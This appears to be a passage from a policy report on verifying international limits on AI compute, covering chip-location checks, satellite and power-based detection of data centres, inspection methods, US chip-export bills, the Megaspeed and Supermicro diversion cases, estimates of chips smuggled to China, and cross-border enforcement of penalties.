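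Timing a chip's replies to a server can also help to show where the chip is. The server sends a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there. A fast enough reply shows that a chip licensed for Singapore is not in China, though it might be across the border in Malaysia. Network congestion can delay replies from nearby chips too, so a slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been moved.

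*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers around the world would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. It rates the software version of the method as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no new science. Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in November 2024, when they expected it to take two to four years. They assumed a stronger opponent, a government with excellent laboratories, and doubted that existing chips protect their keys well enough against one. The method will probably be good enough to catch smugglers well before it is good enough to verify compliance with a treaty between the United States and China.

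### Finding the chips that already exist

Inspectors have to reconstruct the ownership history of older chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, or three million, though it looked only for large sites. Under an agreement, owners would have to declare where the rest are, and inspectors could concentrate on finding undeclared chips.

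Satellites can search for data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for a detection limit of 10 megawatts is thin and comes mainly from one test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in the sample, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the test can't show where in that range detection begins to fail.

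The table shows what sites of different sizes could do, assuming that the chips run at 40% of full speed.

| H100s at the site | Power | Can satellites pick it out? | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |
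| 1,000 | 1 MW | Rarely | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |

Suppose satellites can find every site of 10 megawatts or more but nothing smaller, and a million H100s remain untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten think about that many would still be untraced after further work. Those chips could be split among 200 sites of 5,000 each, all too small for satellites to find. Each site could finish a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 58 days but would need 19 months for 10<sup>26</sup>. Satellites would therefore be a reasonable safeguard for a treaty with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but nearly useless for one with MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, which each site could reach in six days.

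Most untraced chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has asked about them, so this example is pessimistic in that respect. However, it also treats each site separately, which is optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume as a precaution that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Ten of the 200 sites could then together reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 58 days.

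Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres if power companies cooperate. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other customers use that much power.

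All of these methods become less reliable when a government tries to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should rely mainly on tracking chips and search for secret data centres only as a supplement. If inspectors track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow. A hidden stock of a million H100s would equal only about 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, and its share of the world total would shrink each year. But better algorithms would let those chips do more.

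### Confirming what declared sites do

Inspectors who can enter a site can always check compliance reliably by switching off the power and making sure it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort. All the other methods are meant to let permitted work continue. If none of them were ready, members of an agreement would have to choose between trusting each other and shutting down useful data centres.

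Power meters are the simplest of these methods. They show how busy a site's computers are, but they can't distinguish language-model training from a climate simulation. Adding data on network traffic and memory use helps a great deal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, the operators in that study had no reason to mislead anyone, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who do. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone, either.

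Network taps, which are devices on the cables between chips, collect more detailed evidence by copying the data passing through. Inspectors can then compare this data with the work the operator declared. Baker and colleagues note that engineers could add taps to existing data centres, although the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips.

Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared training run. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records the data and code it used in between. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next saved weights. Rerunning 1% of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 29 days on 1,000 H100s. The two results may differ slightly because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so the parties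 have to agree on how large a difference to accept. Researchers have not yet shown that cheating the test is impossible. The test applies only to declared runs, so inspectors still need compute accounting to show that there was no capacity left for undeclared ones.

Another approach is to limit communication between chips, because large training runs need much more of it than answering users does. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with everything outside the group. Such a group could answer users' questions but would contribute little to a large training run. An inspector could check the cabling without seeing any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters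 across continents over ordinary internet connections. Chips built only for answering users might prevent training more reliably. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, published in March 2026, notes a growing market for such chips but warns that a determined state might still be able to train on today's versions.

Security features on the chip could eventually provide the most detailed evidence. Some AI chips already will not start with unapproved software and can produce a signed record of what they ran. Nvidia's H100 also has counters that record its operations. But designers built the security features to protect cloud customers and the counters to help engineers find faults, not to withstand tampering by a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. The H100's protected mode also works much better for small tasks on single chips than for a training run on thousands.

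### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees can reveal things that no instrument measures, such as the purpose of a project or the existence of a second site, and a whistleblower programme needs no new technology. Its value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it falls to 18%, so small sites are harder to discover through their staff, as well as from space. A government would also choose the most loyal people for a secret project, so the chance of a report could be much lower.

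Inspectors can also interview staff separately and compare their answers, as nuclear inspectors have done, but this depends on people being unable to lie consistently. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, to confirm that they have not joined a secret project. They believe governments could begin this within a year. Such tracking would seriously intrude on the lives of people who are not suspected of anything, so a treaty would need to limit what officials may ask and how long they may keep the answers.

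### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from usable today to speculative. The table uses these ratings where available and follows Baker and colleagues for network taps and whistleblowers.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns a chip and where it should be | Near-term | Depends on honest reports |
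| Site visits | Which chips are at a declared site | Usable today | Needs access and many inspectors |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | Chip's key may not be secure |
| Power measurement | How hard a site is working | Usable today for rough estimates | Cannot identify the work |
| Network taps | Whether chips did the declared work | Needs research | Mostly unbuilt and untested |
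| Rerunning training | Whether a declared run is genuine | Needs research | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Secure features on the chip | Which code ran, and on what | Needs research for treaty use | Not proven against governments |
| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Usable today | Unpredictable |

The methods that a treaty most needs are the least developed. On-chip meters, for example, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. They also have to be in place while a few companies still make nearly all the advanced chips, because otherwise nobody could require every manufacturer to include them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that this period will end between about 2032 and 2036. If work began in early 2027 and took the full eight years, the meters would not be widespread until 2035, which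 is too late if the period ends in 2032.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They think governments cannot verify rules for computing in data centres today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their plan is faster because it attaches special-purpose monitoring hardware to existing data centres instead of waiting for a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one design, a secure processor sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. These estimates are more relevant to an early treaty, but nobody has yet tested such a system at the scale of a frontier data centre.

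*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the devices don't have to be impossible to defeat, as long as they show signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. A government might be able to alter a few chips in a laboratory, but it could hardly alter thousands without leaving traces that a random inspection would find. A flaw that someone introduces during design or manufacturing is a more serious danger, because every chip would then have it.

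Combining methods also makes up for some of their weaknesses. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: on-chip features, network taps, other sensors (such as power meters), whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, three together would have an 87.5% chance, and all six would have about a 98% chance. The real gain would be smaller because some layers can fail for the same reason. For example, staff too frightened to report a violation will probably also lie in an interview.

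Baker and colleagues expect that the verification layers that depend on people will be available first, and that parties could still get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. For the next few years, a treaty would therefore have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras, factory records and spies. That could work for an agreement about where large numbers of chips are, but it would work much less well for detailed rules about what developers may do with them.

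### Inspection and secrecy

Harack and colleagues consider the conflict between inspection and secrecy to be the central political obstacle to some agreements. The conflict is worst when a country has to prove that it did not do something. A developer can prove that it ran a safety test by showing the records of that test, but to prove that it ran nothing forbidden, it has to account for everything its chips were used for.

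Inspectors can check some claims without seeing the data behind them. As training proceeds, the developer gives inspectors a hash of each file and keeps the file itself. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals practically nothing about the file's contents but changes if anyone alters them. If inspectors later ask to rerun part of the training, they can use the hashes to check whether the developer has supplied the original files. They can also compare hashes to check that the model a government tested is the one the developer is using.

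The rerun could take place in a data centre that both sides have examined and guard together. The developer would submit its files, the centre would release only "match" or "no match", and the operators would then wipe the memory. Harack and colleagues make such a centre a main part of their plan. Scher and Thiergart call for work on it to start early but consider it difficult, because each side must be sure that the other has not hidden anything in the building, the chips or the software.

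Neither side would trust a monitoring device made by the other. A Chinese official would not allow an American-made tap in a military data centre, and an American official would not believe the readings from a Chinese-made one. The two sides could publish the design, build more devices than they need and let each other take apart some chosen at random. Harack and colleagues recommend opening the equipment to inspection but keeping the test questions secret, so that a developer can trust the equipment but cannot prepare for them.

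Keeping AI data centres away from military bases is sometimes the best way to protect military secrets, because a government can then admit inspectors to the data centres without showing them the bases. This separation does not help with AI inside weapons. Harack and colleagues think detailed rules for such systems would remain difficult to verify even after five years of preparation, because inspectors would have to examine the weapons themselves.

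If monitoring equipment could also shut chips down, whoever controlled it could disable a rival's economy, so countries that import their chips would have good reason to refuse it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A first agreement would be safer still if it used equipment that can only observe and left the response to governments.

### Chip-location bills in the US Congress

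The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose from several methods, including location signals from the chip, inspections and statements by the company.

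These options differ greatly in value. If the department accepted companies' statements alone, a smuggler's customer could keep lying, and the law would change little. The blogger Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair because an operator who knows the date can prepare. The department could fix this in its regulations without waiting for Congress.

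The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more positive in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so and acknowledges that Nvidia never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But his account fits the low cost estimates for location checks, and the association's doubts make more sense if applied to determined governments than to smugglers.

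Nvidia also has commercial reasons for caution. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip had tracking or remote shutdown functions, which American politicians had called for. Nvidia denied that it did, and has argued that kill switches and back doors would make chips less secure for everyone. A location check requires neither a kill switch nor a back door, but foreign buyers may not believe that.

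Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that Jensen Huang's affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and his later testimony to Congress, had given the chip bills new momentum. It also reported that lawmakers might attach them to the annual defence bill, which the president would find hard to veto. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures the same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Both chambers still have to vote on the defence bill.

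The law would help a later treaty by getting location checks into use and exposing their faults. It would not be enough to verify compliance with a treaty, because it covers only exported chips and does not address what they compute. China would presumably want the same information about chips inside the United States, and servers that no American company or agency controls.

### The developers' request of July 2026

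On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. Its 1,171 listed signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They fear that AI systems could soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control them. They also point out that neither companies nor countries want to slow down alone.

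The statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause, only the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support as companies, according to MTS Live's *7/28*.

The request is useful evidence that people who build frontier models consider the lack of verification a real obstacle. It is weaker evidence that their companies would accept inspections, because it does not commit the companies to anything. The signatories ask the government for tools that engineers would have to test in the companies' own data centres. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets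 involved.

Some of this work has begun on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system that uses network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies are unsurprisingly optimistic about the tools they develop, but Lucid's arrangement lets outsiders check whether that optimism is justified. A rack holds dozens of chips at most, whereas a frontier training run uses many thousands. A frontier developer could help close that gap by lending part of a working cluster for a few weeks and letting a rival's engineers try to evade verification.

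## Investigating and punishing violations across borders

When inspectors find that chips are missing, governments still have to identify who moved them, prove it, and collect penalties from people and companies that may all be abroad. Chip diversion cases are the best evidence of how well governments can do this, because American and Singaporean authorities have pursued several large ones since 2024, while enforcement of the rules on models has hardly begun.

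### Which state has jurisdiction

A state can often apply its law to conduct abroad, but it cannot send its police there without the other government's consent. The usual grounds for applying the law are territory (part of the offence took place in the country), nationality (the offender is its citizen or company) and effects (conduct elsewhere caused substantial harm at home). US courts have relied on effects since an antitrust case against the aluminium maker Alcoa in 1945, and the EU's highest court accepted a similar test in 2017.

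US jurisdiction in the largest chip-smuggling prosecution so far rests mainly on territory. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises an indictment of a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, a general manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. They allegedly sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States, so American courts can try the two Taiwanese defendants for what they did in Asia. The co-founder is a US citizen, which is a further basis for jurisdiction.

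Jurisdiction over a Thai company that buys used servers from a Malaysian one is harder to justify. The United States claims authority over the goods themselves, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule binds whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. European governments rejected a similar claim in 1982, when the United States tried to stop their companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Some governments ordered the companies to deliver anyway, and the United States gave way within months.

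The EU AI Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Few governments object to this basis for jurisdiction, because the company chose to sell there. The Act does not cover a developer that stays out of the EU market, even if its model later causes harm in Europe.

### Obtaining evidence abroad

The Megaspeed case shows how two friendly governments can investigate the same company without helping each other much. Megaspeed is a cloud company registered in Singapore. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, according to a joint statement that the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation into Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore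 Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) says that Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when officers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to check on the company's servers.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police were instead investigating possible false declarations about where the servers would go. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. To prove a declaration false, the police had to show that the servers had then gone somewhere else, and the evidence for that was in other countries. They asked Supermicro for information and got little. They sought American help on 7 July 2025 and have repeated the request several times since that September, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it has received only limited information or assistance. American prosecutors may have wanted to protect their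 own case against people linked to Supermicro, though neither government has said so.

In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it had too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive over the declarations. The police gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. The two governments have since committed to discussing the case, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

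Nobody has publicly established whether any of Megaspeed's chips reached China, or how many. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, collects the reported figures. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had located substantially all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. An independent count of serial numbers could settle the dispute, but it would need the consent of every country where the chips are supposed to be.

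Governments normally request evidence under mutual legal assistance treaties. These requests can take months, and many countries help only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law. A false customs declaration usually meets that condition, but a breach of another country's chip controls often does not. Since 2018, Chinese law has also forbidden people and organisations in China to assist foreign criminal proceedings without official approval, and a 2021 law requires them to get approval before giving foreign courts or police any data stored there.

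Prosecutors can sometimes avoid these problems by tracing payments through domestic records. According to court documents described by The Wire China, a customer wired $1.5 million to Hao Global, a Houston company, on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hao Global's owner paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Bank and sales records that an American court could obtain were enough to connect the customer to the order.

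A treaty could improve on this by requiring members to make chip diversion a crime and to notify each other when they open a case. If the duty to notify had existed in February 2025, American and Singaporean investigators could have compared their records four months earlier. The treaty could also let members form joint investigation teams, as EU countries do, so that investigators can share evidence within the team without making a new request each time.

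### Trials, fines and listings

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and usually the defendant's presence. US export law allows up to 20 years in prison for each wilful violation. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, which requires a lower standard of proof. It can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which cuts the company off from American goods without a trial.

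To add a company to the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from several departments adds companies by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. The Bureau listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026 (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now face a presumption of denial, but the rule contains no statement that any diversion took place.

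This low standard is reasonable for a preventive measure, since a government that waited for a conviction could lose thousands of chips in the meantime. But a listing can destroy a cloud company just as a conviction can, and the company learns little about the evidence. Listing is also slower than it looks. Megaspeed was listed 17 months after BIS officers had visited it, although Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The day after the listing, Singapore's prime minister said his country's own investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

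Whoever decides must also be independent of the companies involved. After the visit in June 2025, the US Department of Justice took over the criminal investigation. Leading House Democrats have asked for records on whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether officials halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The government's statement alleges no wrongdoing by Nvidia or officials.

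### What the prosecutions have achieved

The table shows the main cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Quantity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them allegedly diverted in a few weeks | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant reported as a fugitive |
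| Megaspeed | 136,000 chips imported, 50,000 missing in Nvidia's first audit | On the Entity List; investigations continue |
| Singapore's server-fraud cases | No official total | Four people and four companies charged by July 2026 |

The Hao Global figures come from the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The Department says the authorities seized chips worth more than $50 million in the wider operation. By the US government's count, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor cases since January 2025.

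The Supermicro case shows why passing an inspection does not prove that a buyer still has its servers. Between 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, supposedly for its own use. The indictment alleges that the defendants filled the company's warehouse with thousands of non-working copies when the manufacturer's auditors came in August 2025. Before a later visit by the Commerce Department, a warehouse camera recorded a broker and another man using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the copies. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the broker pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026.

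Switching on a random sample of servers would have exposed the copies. Anyone at the manufacturer could also have exposed them by comparing the servers' power needs with local data-centre capacity. Grunewald points out that $2.5 billion of servers need more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand, where the buyer was reportedly based, has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in total.

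According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors filed the indictment against the three defendants in secret on 17 March 2026 so that agents could arrest the men before they knew about it, and unsealed it two days later. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that the co-founder pleaded not guilty on 1 April. The manager from the Taiwan office was still at large in March. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China, so a suspect who stays in either may never stand trial.

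### How many chips reached China

Court cases reveal only the diversion that investigators have noticed, so analysts have to estimate the rest. The estimates below cover different periods and use different units.

| Source | Period | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
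| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | A minimum only |

*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises the first of these. CNAS researchers used news reports and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's analyst projected the CNAS figure forward.

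Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same number from both the export side and the Chinese side. On the export side, it adds up all the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounts allegations that may be wrong and assumes that outsiders have noticed only about a quarter of all diversion, which gives a central estimate of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by how much each is likely to sell and gets about 700,000. The combined figure is the average of the two simulations.

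The weakest part of the calculation is the share of violations that outsiders notice. Epoch AI based this share partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and accepts that it could be anywhere from about 10% to well over half. The total also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, or 89%. If Nvidia really has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the export side of the estimate falls considerably.

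The largest and newest estimate, from the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough power for about 1.5 million H100s, the upper limit given in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Newer chips use more power each, so the true number of chips would be lower, but they also do more work per watt.

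The public evidence consists of trade statistics. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Most of that gap can be explained without any crime, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records only its first destination. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026 cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers reach. They estimate the total value of these servers at $11 billion or more for the year.

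At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips. Even if each needed 2 kilowatts, they would use 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the total. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on private supply-chain data that outsiders cannot check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, found a smaller gap for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in that period, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

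These figures are compatible, since smuggling grew and the SemiAnalysis estimate covers most of another year. It is reasonable to conclude that several hundred thousand H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The evidence that the total is now well over a million is suggestive but much weaker.

### Collecting a penalty from a firm with no local assets

Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's criminal or regulatory fines, so the European Commission usually cannot collect a fine from a developer that has no office, bank account or property in the EU. For example, data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, about €100 million in total. Clearview has disputed their jurisdiction and largely not paid.

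The EU AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there before they sell a general-purpose model. The representative keeps the model's documentation, answers the AI Office's questions, and has to resign and inform the office if the developer breaks the rules. This gives officials someone to contact and early warning of violations, but the Act does not make the representative liable for the developer's fines.

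Excluding the company from the market works better, provided it wants to sell there. The clearest example is the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. In 2017 it admitted sending American equipment to Iran and agreed to pay more than $1 billion in penalties, some of which were suspended. A year later BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible and banned American companies from supplying it. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. To get the ban lifted, it paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

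ZTE gave in because it depended on American chips. Huawei had more money and stronger government support when the United States added it to the Entity List in 2019. Its revenue fell by almost 30% in 2021, but by 2024 had nearly returned to its earlier peak. Small companies can also escape the effects of being listed, because a smuggler can register a new company under another name.

Secondary sanctions also threaten anyone who deals with the violator. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and several Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments. A similar threat could deter a bank in Kuala Lumpur from financing a data centre that hides its customers. But frequent use of such sanctions encourages countries to build payment systems that avoid the dollar.

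Suppliers and lenders sometimes act before anyone has been found guilty. Nanos and colleagues describe how, after the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. These measures stop smugglers faster than a trial could, but they also block honest buyers in those countries.

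Fines deter smugglers only if governments can collect them. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $10 million and sells them in China for $15 million, a markup at the low end of what Epoch AI reports. If the smuggler has a 25% chance of paying the maximum civil fine of $20 million, the expected fine is $5 million, which cancels the profit. If the smuggler operates through a shell company with no assets, there is nothing to collect and the fine has no deterrent effect. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people who live in or travel to a country that will arrest them.

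### How much the regulators can do

BIS had a budget of about $235 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, an increase of nearly a quarter. The United States exports more than $2 trillion of goods a year, so the budget was about 12 cents for every $1,000 of exports, and it also had to cover licensing. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth more than ten times the agency's budget. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) makes a similar comparison.

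The agency had fewer than 200 criminal investigators in 2025 to cover everything from machine tools to missile parts. In 2024, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The agency can also draw on the FBI and customs officers. Only a few companies sell AI servers in large quantities, so a small team that questioned every order above 1,000 chips could cover most of the volume. Higher export penalties do not show that smuggling has fallen. The US government points out that its penalties have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, but a few large settlements can produce such an increase.

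A report by Pour Demain, a policy group, recommends that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. The office had 145 staff in July 2026, but the fairer comparison is with the 72 who worked on AI safety or on regulation and compliance. To reach 160 in time, it would have to add about 20 such people a year while competing for them with companies that pay far more.

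Small teams can still use penalties that need little investigation. The office can prove from its own correspondence that a developer ignored a request for information or refused access to its model. Either offence carries a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, the same as for neglecting safety duties.

A full case takes much longer. The Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, against X in December 2023 and issued the first fine, of €120 million, two years later. If a case about a frontier model opened in January 2027 and took as long, it would end in January 2029. The developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then, so interim restrictions matter more than the final fine.

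Regulators can measure their capacity by how long cases take and how many leads they never follow up. BIS would be falling behind if the time between a suspicious order and the first site visit grew, or if journalists kept finding large diversions before its agents did.

### Sovereignty, blocking laws and trade law

Some governments forbid companies to obey foreign sanctions. The EU's 1996 blocking statute bars European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It does not cover chip controls, and it has had limited effect even on the sanctions it names. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French oil company Total left the country despite the statute, because losing the American market would have been worse than breaking it.

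China's version has more force because China has a large market. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them. EconoTimes reports that Beijing has called the newest chip controls "economic coercion".

A Malaysian data centre that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer needs an American licence to continue after 17 February 2027, and has to establish who owns its customer. The customer may be unable to hand over records stored in China without Beijing's approval. The customer can sue the operator in a Chinese court if the operator ends the contract, but the operator can lose its supply of chips if it continues. The operator's decision will probably depend on whether it has more to lose in China or in the United States, whatever Malaysian law requires.

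Governments can reduce such conflicts by letting the operator send ownership records to its own regulator, which then answers the foreign regulator. A treaty could go further and bar members from applying blocking laws to requests made under it. China would have little reason to accept such a ban for American export controls, but more for rules it had helped write.

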